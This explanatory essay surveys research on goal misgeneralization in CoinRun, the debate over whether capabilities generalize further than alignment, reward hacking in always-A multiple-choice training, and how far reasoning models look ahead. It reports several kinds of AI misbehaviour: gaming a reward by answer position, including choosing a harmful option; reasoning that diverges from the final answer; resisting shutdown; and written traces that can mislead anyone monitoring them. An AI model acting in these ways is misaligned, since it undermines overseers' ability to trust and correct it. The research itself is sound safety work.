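Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealized model in which an early advantage of this kind grows. The model treats an agent as a mixture of fixed behaviours, and training changes only how often the agent uses each one. Behaviour i has a share wᵢ, proportional to e^ηᵢ, and earns an average reward rᵢ. If the whole mixture earns R̄ on average, training changes ηᵢ at the rate

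wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

Behaviours that earn less reward than the best one eventually disappear. If two behaviours tie for best, both become more common as the others decline, but the one with the larger share grows faster.

Suppose an untrained agent runs right 30 percent of the time, heads for the coin 10 percent, and does something that earns nothing the other 60 percent. The first two behaviours always earn a reward of 1. By the time the useless behaviour has fallen to 1 percent, the agent runs right 95 percent of the time and heads for the coin only 4 percent. Real training also changes the behaviours themselves, so this example only illustrates how a small initial preference can come to dominate.

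### What the actor and the critic had learned

The network had two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic. The critic is a value function that helps improve the actor during training but has no role in choosing actions afterwards. The critic could therefore have learned to value the coin even though the actor ignored it.

To check this, Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

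The researchers then changed the game so that the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so they had learned different targets, neither of which was the coin.

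In a planning agent, the critic would be the evaluator and the actor would be the policy prior. If the CoinRun agent had searched with this critic and a correct model of the game, it would probably have collected any coin its simulation could reach. With no coin in reach, it would probably have gone to the wall and stayed near it, much as the one-step corridor agent stayed near the old reward.

The actor may not have had a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues define an agent as goal-directed if pursuing some reward explains its path better than a fixed set of reactions to what it sees. In a small grid world, this definition correctly separated paths to a goal's old location from paths that became random when the starting point changed. But the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to rely on watching the agent. An agent that runs through the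 wall and keeps going isn't trying to reach any particular place. A habit of moving right, combined with skill at avoiding obstacles, describes it about as well as a goal does.

Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally.

The agent's low reward did not come from a general loss of skill, whatever we call its tendency to run right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later checked this more directly in Keys and Chests, another of the original games, where an agent needs keys to open chests but gets a reward only for the chests. It counts how many keys agents carry in levels with at most three reachable chests. Agents with more than three keys are probably collecting them for their own sake, which takes skill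 but earns no reward.

### Does competence or judgement generalize further?

Goal misgeneralization is a much bigger problem if training usually produces it than if it mostly happens in games designed to produce it. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that training will usually produce it once AI systems become capable enough. Soares expects their abilities to generalize far beyond their training at some point, while the good behaviour they learned in training fails to.

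Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work, so training draws very different systems towards the same general competence. But a competent planner can pursue almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparably strong force drawing its goal towards the one its developers intended. He adds that capable systems have an incentive to resist shutdown, whatever their goals, so as they grow more competent they will tend to break the restrictions that training imposed.

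Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), attributes the difference to feedback. When an agent has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and "reality hits back", but it gets no similar feedback when its goal matches the intended one in every training case and differs from it elsewhere.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire, extends this argument to agents that correct themselves. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it uses such an answer to design a bridge, the design fails in simulation, and the model can track down the error. Suppose training has also made the model want to make people depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but it will use its current values to decide whether to change it, and no failed simulation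 will show that the desire is wrong.

An agent may not benefit from feedback in a new situation even when it receives it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing reward. The agent could observe these losses, but it had learned to follow its partner and did not use them to correct its behaviour.

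In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Reward models, which developers train to score a language model's answers, often need only a small addition to an existing network. Language models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people write about them so much. Millidge adds that children know what they want long before they can get it, and that an evaluator can stay safe in unfamiliar situations by rating anything uncertain as bad.

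Byrnes attributes a related argument to Millidge and Quintin Pope, another critic of Soares's position. People have preferences about things nobody can do yet. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. If training can give an AI system such preferences, they could still guide it after it becomes much more capable.

This argument assumes that a system that can judge outcomes well will act on its judgements. Soares isn't reassured that language models answer moral questions well, because understanding what people value is different from being motivated by it. Byrnes similarly questions whether a system would stay motivated to be helpful once it starts discovering new ideas and options for itself. Keeping people closely involved might help, because they could say what they want as each new option appears, but Byrnes remains mostly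 pessimistic.

Judging isn't always easier than doing. For example, it can be harder to confirm that a program has no security flaws than to write it. Millidge acknowledges that reward models may have weak spots that a system could find by optimizing directly against them. KataGo's evaluator had a weak spot of this kind, though an opponent found it rather than KataGo itself.

Soares's argument also faces objections. It relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. Byrnes describes replies by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that people still have children and haven't died out. Byrnes also considers evolution a poor model of how developers will train advanced AI systems. Another objection is that developers can correct goals as well as beliefs by training on examples of what people prefer.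 That works only in situations the examples cover, or if the system generalizes from them as intended.

CoinRun provides some evidence about how much correction an agent needs. Armstrong and colleagues developed a method in which the agent examined images from the new levels without receiving any rewards. It then formed two hypotheses, one that the reward was for collecting the coin and the other that it was for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two images, and the agent trained further on the chosen hypothesis. It then collected the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, compared with 65.4 percent for an agent that pursued both hypotheses without this help.

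The agent could not learn from the new levels which hypothesis was right, as Soares would expect. But a single choice by a person settled it, which fits Millidge's view that values are easy to specify once a system has the relevant concepts. An advanced AI system may face many more plausible hypotheses, and people may find it harder to tell which is right.

### Losing accuracy and losing the target

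The dispute combines two questions. One is whether search and planning methods work in a wider range of situations than evaluators do. The other is whether an evaluator remains accurate in a new situation, and whether it still measures progress towards the intended goal.

An evaluator can lose its accuracy while keeping its target, as the goal-reading evaluator did when a wall blocked the corridor and as KataGo's does with rings. It can also stay accurate for the wrong target, as the corridor's narrow evaluator did when the reward moved and it kept giving exact scores for reaching the old square.

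Most of Millidge's reasons concern how accurately a system can judge unfamiliar outcomes, while Soares worries mainly about what the system pursues. Both could be right, because a system could understand human values very well in new situations and still pursue something else.

The distinction between skill and goal isn't always sharp. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging a proposed target requires skill, because an agent has to know whether and how it can reach the target. Agents that plan may therefore choose bad targets partly because they misjudge which ones they can reach.

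CoinRun bears on the question about targets, but it can't show whether search transfers better than evaluation. Its agents run no explicit search, and a single network learned both the skill that transferred and the tendency to run right. MuZero provides better evidence on that comparison, and it suggests that search often does poorly in new settings when the evaluator does.

The training levels probably explain why the skill transferred and the goal did not. Obstacles were arranged in many different ways across the 100,000 levels, so the agent had to learn a general way of avoiding them. But the coin was always in the same place, so the agent didn't have to learn to look for it. If the coin's position had varied and the obstacles had not, we might expect an agent that recognizes the coin anywhere but fails at unfamiliar obstacles. Langosco and colleagues say that agents tend to memorize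 simple sequences of actions when their training environment isn't varied enough.

CoinRun therefore shows that skill can generalize further than a goal, but not that it always will. Soares's argument also depends on ordinary training resembling CoinRun, where training tests competence constantly and in varied ways but includes few situations that distinguish the intended goal from similar ones. That seems plausible for goals that matter mainly in situations developers can't safely create, such as a chance to take control of important infrastructure. It is less plausible for everyday helpfulness, which developers can test in a wide variety of conversations.

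### When the right answer is always A

Language models can learn the wrong lesson in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the sum, but the examples were also consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question.

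*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a close counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models by rewarding correct answers. In one version, the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

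Many of the models learned to choose A. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose it 94 percent of the time and got 31 percent of the questions right, compared with 82 percent after training with shuffled options. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could also check whether they had worked out the right answer and then chosen a different one. The table shows how often another language model judged that they had. The last column gives the results after the A-trained models had 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

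| Model | Trained with shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3% | 5% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A model that reasoned perfectly but always chose A would score about 75 percent on this measure, so the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model came close to the maximum. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave 19 percent for this model and 0 percent for the same model trained with shuffled options.

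These results count against the assumption that a model which judges well will act on its judgements. The reasoning often identified the correct answer, but training had rewarded only the final letter. The training may have encouraged this split between reasoning and answer, because the models first learned to answer with a letter alone and wrote their reasoning before the answer only in the last stage. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone doesn't explain which models learned it.

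The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from fields such as biology and logic, the smallest model in the table chose A 77 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. Mishra and colleagues then gave the model a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84 percent of attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but reversing the options shows that the model chose by position and had not come to prefer harm.

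Barzdukas and colleagues built a model to fail in this way. They first taught a small language model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, who answered the same science questions. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40 percent to zero.

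The model could still answer the questions. Training had selected the character that did best on label A, and nothing in training penalized that character's refusals on label B. The experiment shows that this can happen, but a model with two characters this neatly separated is unlikely to arise by accident.

Goals and values can also generalize further than developers intend. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, makes a language model behave badly across many subjects.

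Making good behaviour generalize deliberately may be harder. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems with models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The choice of documents changed behaviour in tests similar to the training material, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the two kinds of training led to similar alignment scores. OpenAI describes these as early results, and other forms of this training may generalize better.

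## Language models that reason before moving in four-in-a-row

Some of the language models trained on multiple-choice questions worked out the right answer in writing and then chose option A anyway. The text a model writes to itself before answering, called test-time reasoning, often reads like a search. The model suggests a step, works out where it leads, judges the result, and tries something else if the result is bad. If this is search, language models look ahead and estimate much as AlphaZero and MuZero do, and we can ask how far ahead they look. But a model's writing may not determine its choice, so we also have to ask whether the lookahead affects what it does.

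### A search written out in a line

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A model might try 30 + 4 = 34, work out that 25 and 3 can't turn 34 into 32, and start again with 30 − 25 = 5. Adding 3 gives 8, and 8 × 4 = 32.

Here a single network proposes the next step (the role of a policy prior), predicts the result (a world model) and judges whether that result is promising (an evaluator). The chess model MAV also combined these roles, but only for four board games. A general language model has learned from text about almost everything and takes its goal from the prompt, so its evaluator can at least try to score progress towards nearly any goal that someone can describe.

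*LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes a model's reasoning trace, the full text of its reasoning, as a search tree written out in sequence. In principle, a language model searching this way has an advantage over ordinary tree search, which usually scores each situation separately. The model can use everything it has tried so far, so a dead end in one branch can help it avoid a similar branch.

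Developers mostly don't teach this kind of reasoning step by step. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more likely, including any checks and fresh starts. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives.

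This only works if the model already checks its results and backtracks occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two small models of similar size the same training on Countdown. Qwen, which already did both often, reached about 60 percent accuracy, while Llama, which rarely did either, reached about 30 percent. When the researchers showed Llama examples of these behaviours before training, it caught up with Qwen, even if all the examples ended in wrong answers. Examples with filler text of the same length didn't help, which suggests that Llama had lacked these search habits rather than room to write.

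Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. It was presumably still checking each combination without writing the checks down, so a written trace can leave out some of the search.

### Where the comparison with tree search breaks down

AlphaZero always plays the move its search explored most. A language model has no fixed rule linking its reasoning to its move. The move is more text, which the earlier reasoning may influence strongly or hardly at all.

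A language model's record of its search is also less orderly than AlphaZero's. A model may write that it will try a different approach without identifying which earlier point it is returning to. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) reports that reasoning models took invalid steps, explored the same options repeatedly and drew conclusions that didn't follow from their own work. The paper describes the models as wandering through possible solutions instead of exploring them systematically, which can be good enough for simple problems but fails badly as problems get harder.

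A separate program can supply the missing order. In a method called Tree of Thoughts, the program stores the tree and decides which branch to extend, while the language model proposes the next steps and may also score them. Other systems use Monte Carlo tree search for this. DeepSeek's researchers tried it but dropped it. One difficulty is that the number of possible next steps grows exponentially with the length of each step's text, as Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*. The program can therefore consider only the few steps the model proposes, and the model may propose different ones if asked again.

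Kang and colleagues compared two ways of searching on three kinds of puzzle: stacking blocks, finding a way through a grid with obstacles, and a simplified Sokoban. In one, a small language model wrote out its whole search as text. In the other, a program ran a best-first search, and the same kind of model scored each option given only the current situation and the goal. The model that wrote out its search had the whole history as input, but it did not reliably do better.

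The program had an advantage because it computed the result of every action exactly, while the reasoning model had to predict each one. But when Kang and colleagues changed the format so that each step named the earlier situation it continued from, the reasoning model solved more puzzles than the program, and in fewer steps. It still had to predict the results, so much of its earlier trouble must have come from losing track of which situation each step continued from.

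### A tournament of 27 models

*LinTree* trained its models on searches in a fixed format. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what ordinary reasoning models do by having them play four-in-a-row. Other researchers had estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in this game. Four-in-a-row is much rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves. The prompt explained the rules and gave the current board.

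The tournament had 27 entrants, a few of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. The companies behind 13 of the entrants release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so Chen and colleagues analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces.

Another language model, GPT-5, turned each trace into a search tree. Each move the player considered became a branch, each reply it expected from the opponent became a branch of that branch, and so on. The researchers checked GPT-5's trees against 140 traces they had transcribed by hand. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6 percent of them and the entire tree right in 75 percent. When it got a tree wrong, it was usually off by a single move.

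Players that built larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played in the tournament at two reasoning settings, and it built larger trees and won more games at the higher one. Nothing else differed between the two entries, so this is good evidence that the additional reasoning helped.

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and a range of 1.00 to 3.48 between models. So much of the time, a model considered its own move and at most one reply. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but after the researchers accounted for this breadth, depth had no detectable effect on winning. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it included only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper.

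The comparison with people is also rough. The estimate for people is probably too high, and the figures for models may be too low because Chen and colleagues counted only moves that a model wrote down.

### Four accounts of how a model chooses

A model could look only two moves ahead and still make good use of what it found. To test whether the models did this, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each chosen move from the tree that preceded it. They compared four formulas that scored positions by counting patterns of pieces, much like the program researchers had fitted to human players.

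- The no-tree formula ignored the trace and scored the position after every legal move.
- The myopic formula scored the position after each move that the model had considered, and ignored everything deeper.
- The full-tree formula scored the positions at the ends of the branches and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move among those in the tree.
- The discount formula blended the last two, with an adjustable weight on the deeper positions.

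An invented example shows how the predictions differ. Suppose a model considers moves A and B. The position after A scores 3, but the trace includes a reply that creates two threats at once and lowers the score to −5. The position after B scores 1, and the only reply in the trace lowers it to 0. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues used to turn scores into choices, the myopic formula gives A a probability of 88 percent, and the full-tree formula gives it less than 1 percent. The discount formula favours A as long as the deeper positions carry less than about 29 percent of the weight.

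The researchers fitted the formulas to 13 of the models, leaving out one that had produced too few usable trees. The myopic formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the myopic formula was right in 1,236 turns and the full-tree formula in 512. In the discount formula, the best weight on deeper positions was close to zero for every model. By contrast, a formula that searches the tree had predicted people's moves in this game better than a myopic one.

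Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns, because an evaluator with the wrong patterns might have made the deeper positions look useless. The myopic formula still did better for all 13 models. But the weight on deeper positions was now above zero for three of them, at 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so the claim that deeper positions count for nothing is too strong for at least those three.

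The trees themselves may also put the full-tree formula at a disadvantage. The 140 hand-transcribed traces contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies and 164 moves beyond that, so most first moves had no reply at all. The formula therefore compared positions one move ahead with positions three or four moves ahead, and took the opponent's best reply from a list that might contain just one. Chen and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the two formulas apart by generating artificial choices from each, using the same trees. For 12 of the 13 models, the method identified the right formula whichever one had generated the choices. But a language model that used its deeper analysis in some less orderly way would fit neither formula well, and might look myopic.

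Other results show that the models relied on their policy priors and evaluators instead. For models that considered only a few moves, knowing which moves they considered was a big help in predicting their choice, so the policy prior had determined much of the decision before any analysis began. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own also won more games. An evaluator that scores an opponent's unblocked three-in-a-row as very bad provides the benefit of a deeper search without simulating the winning reply.

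### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A formula that predicts a choice doesn't show what caused it. Chen and colleagues therefore took traces from three of the models, deleted parts of them, and had each model choose a move again based on what was left. The models had to answer almost immediately, so they couldn't redo the deleted analysis.

They always deleted the closing paragraphs that gave the model's decision. Deleting only these paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1 percent of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they deleted more.

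| What the researchers deleted besides the announcement | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| All analysis of the rejected move with the largest branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Analysis of the chosen move, except paragraphs naming only the model's own first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs naming only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

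The first two rows show that the reasoning affects which move the models choose. Removing the analysis of the chosen move often led the models to choose a different one, while removing the analysis of a rejected move made almost no difference. Even without the analysis of the chosen move, two of the three models still made the original move in most turns. They may have got the move from their opening description of the board, or seen it directly without written reasoning.

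The evidence for the claim of myopia is in the third row. Restoring only the first-step paragraphs brought back the original move nearly every time, although most of the deeper lookahead was still missing. Adding the opponent's replies made little further difference.

But a first-step paragraph can contain a conclusion that rests on deeper analysis. If a model works through three replies to a move, then writes in a new paragraph that the move looks strong, that paragraph names only the model's own move. The researchers would therefore have put it back, and the model could have followed the verdict without the analysis behind it. The experiment shows that the models don't need to reread their deeper analysis when they choose a move, but that analysis may still have shaped the verdict. Also deleting the verdicts, or reversing the outcome of a deep line and letting the model continue from there,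 would test this more directly.

The fitted formulas and the deletions have different weaknesses, and both suggest that these models decided mostly by judging the position right after each candidate move.

### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, and more than one could be true. The first is that language models are bad at keeping track of results in the search. To use a deep line, a model has to find the result at the end of it, perhaps thousands of words back, and carry that result step by step to the first move. *LinTree* supports this explanation, since its models searched better once the text made the tree's structure explicit, though they were very small models solving puzzles without an opponent.

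Alternatively, the models may use deeper lines for something other than working backwards from the end, such as spotting a dangerous threat. This is consistent with the finding that the better players gave extra weight to their opponents' threats.

The third explanation is that ignoring distant positions is a sensible response to a poor world model. Suppose a model updates the board correctly 90 percent of the time for each move it imagines. Four moves ahead, only 66 percent of its imagined boards are right, and a choice based on them could easily be worse than one based on the board after a single move. Errors of this kind may also be why MuZero played worse with very large searches.

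MAV, which predicted chess positions almost perfectly, played better when it wrote out larger trees. This fits the third explanation, but MAV had also trained on trees that included scores, which would have helped with the bookkeeping. A cleaner test would give a reasoning model the exact board after every move it imagines. If the model then began to act on deeper positions, distrust of its own predictions would probably be what had stopped it before; otherwise, the bookkeeping would be the more likely cause.

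Chen and colleagues suggest that the models write out deep lines they don't use because nothing discourages them from doing so. Thinking takes a person time and effort, so people playing a new game keep their simulations short. A model rewarded only for correct answers isn't penalized for writing analysis that has no effect. The resulting traces look like an expert's work even though the model's choices resemble a beginner's. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning could therefore mistake an elaborate plan for the cause of an action that had a much simpler cause.

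### Long tasks with a short lookahead

The study covers one game and only models whose full reasoning was available, and the deletions covered only three of those models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do things that seem to require planning very far ahead. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In November 2026, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026)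 describes as a central algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture.

Newer models may simply search deeper and make better use of what they find. Completing long tasks doesn't by itself show this, because a task's length doesn't measure how far ahead a model looks. The figure of a working week comes from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains. A week of work can consist of thousands of small decisions, few of which require thinking a week ahead.

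A step in a language model's search can also be much larger than a move in a board game. Sharon notes that it may be one action or a whole series of actions. A mathematician might plan to prove one lemma, use it to bound an error, and then combine the two results. That plan is three steps deep, but each step could take a month. Reasoning can't be divided into steps in any fixed way, so a depth of 1.78 moves in four-in-a-row has no obvious equivalent in a proof.

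Large steps allow a program to look far ahead without a deep search, but they make evaluation harder. The evaluator must estimate whether a lemma is likely to be true, whether it can be proved, and whether it would help, all before anyone has worked out the details. The Sokoban programs that searched between subgoals ran into this problem when the subgoals were too far apart to reach. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) makes evaluation easier by having the model split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals. A partial solution can then receive credit for each subgoal it meets, even if it is far from solving the whole problem.

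A model that can act as it reasons can avoid much of the prediction. A coding agent can change a program, run the tests and read the result instead of predicting what the change will do. A proof checker can similarly test a step in a proof. The one-step agent in the walled corridor kept walking into the wall because it had no record of failing there. A language model keeps its earlier attempts in its text, so it can notice the failure and try another way without looking further ahead.

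Observing the results of actions can replace lookahead only when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a bad edit to a program. A player can't take back a move in four-in-a-row, and noticing that a payment or the publication of a secret was a mistake doesn't reverse it. In such cases, observation reveals the mistake too late.

Acting and observing may also change how much computation goes on inside the network. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, switched off individual layers while models worked through tasks such as writing code over several turns. In the first turn, the middle and later layers had little effect on what the model would write next, but by the fourth turn many of them had become important. This kind of depth needn't mean that the model simulates more steps into the future, but it is another reason not to treat the written trace as a full account of the computation.

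If quick and reliable feedback makes up for a short lookahead, models should do worse where such feedback is missing. METR's latest results fit this prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker on those that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lack of feedback during the task may not be the only reason, because developers also find it harder to train models on work they can't check automatically. Either way, the models' evaluator is less reliable on these tasks, so searching further with the same evaluator would not necessarily help.

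## Whether longer reasoning makes language models more coherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the longer language models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors were. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect. Even if a model makes little use of its deeper lookahead, longer reasoning gives it more chances to notice mistakes, which could make repeated attempts at the same task agree more.

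Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. Many arguments about AI risk describe a system that persistently pursues a wrong goal. A system could also do damage that serves no goal, as a badly run factory might. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

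To tell the two kinds of failure apart, the researchers give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual attempts fall from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it ranges from 0, when every attempt fails in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

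Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass ten tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model passes a test with probability p, its average squared error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). The table averages these figures over the ten tests for three invented models.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
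|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Passes each test 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The top two models fail equally often, but only one fails predictably. The last model rarely fails but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes what errors are like, not how many there are. On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so harder tests don't automatically raise it, and a test that a model always fails adds no variance.

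On multiple-choice questions, the measure also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model gets a four-option question right 40 percent of the time, the squared-error version gives 0.4 when its wrong answers are all the same and 0.6 when they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms for multiple-choice questions, and the squared-error version gave similar results.

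### Longer attempts at the same question

The experiments, run in summer 2025, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result. The researchers also asked the models about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For the science and knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance in those results includes sensitivity to the prompt.

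Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and this held for every model and kind of task tested. In SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so to separate length from difficulty, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although it was about as accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions can't account for this gap, because both halves cover the same questions.

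Other explanations remain possible because the researchers observed the length of these attempts but did not control it. A model may write more when an attempt is going badly, in which case the difficulty causes both the length and the erratic answer. The questions may also contribute, since for some of them a short argument can plausibly support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more even if length had no effect on the model.

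In another comparison, Hägele and colleagues influenced the length directly by changing the reasoning budget that a user can set. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is better evidence about the effect of letting a model think longer, though companies don't disclose exactly what the setting changes. The researchers suspect that larger budgets allow more backtracking and correction. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts. An unusually long attempt is therefore a warning sign, but we can't conclude that cutting it short would have helped.

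Combining several attempts reduces variance more reliably than longer reasoning does. With o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from E attempts cut the variance to about 1/E of its original value and did not change the bias. Combining attempts is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

### Switching reasoning off

The same Qwen3 model can answer with or without written reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had two sizes of Qwen3 answer each problem in five benchmarks eight times with reasoning and eight times without, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning made matches more common in all ten comparisons. On 500 maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent for the smaller model. The result also held when the comparison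 was limited to problems the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, in all nine cases with enough such problems.

This is compatible with the rise in error-incoherence because the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model without reasoning always gets a four-option question wrong and picks each of the three wrong options equally often. Two wrong answers match a third of the time, and error-incoherence is also one third. With reasoning, the model is right half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its wrong answers now always match, but error-incoherence rises to one half because the model's answers vary between right and wrong.

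*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports contrary evidence on repeated mistakes, from an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam with a misleading passage added to some questions. When misled, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while models that reason by default gave slightly more varied answers. Both kinds lost about the same amount of accuracy. The experiment compared different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference.

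### Larger models and an imitated optimizer

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions.

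A rise in error-incoherence can be a sign of progress. If a small model always fails a test and a larger one passes it 30 percent of the time, error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.3.

The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. They saw this as a simple attempt to train a mesa-optimizer, and wanted to know whether a model learns the right target before it learns to pursue it reliably. The surface was

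f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

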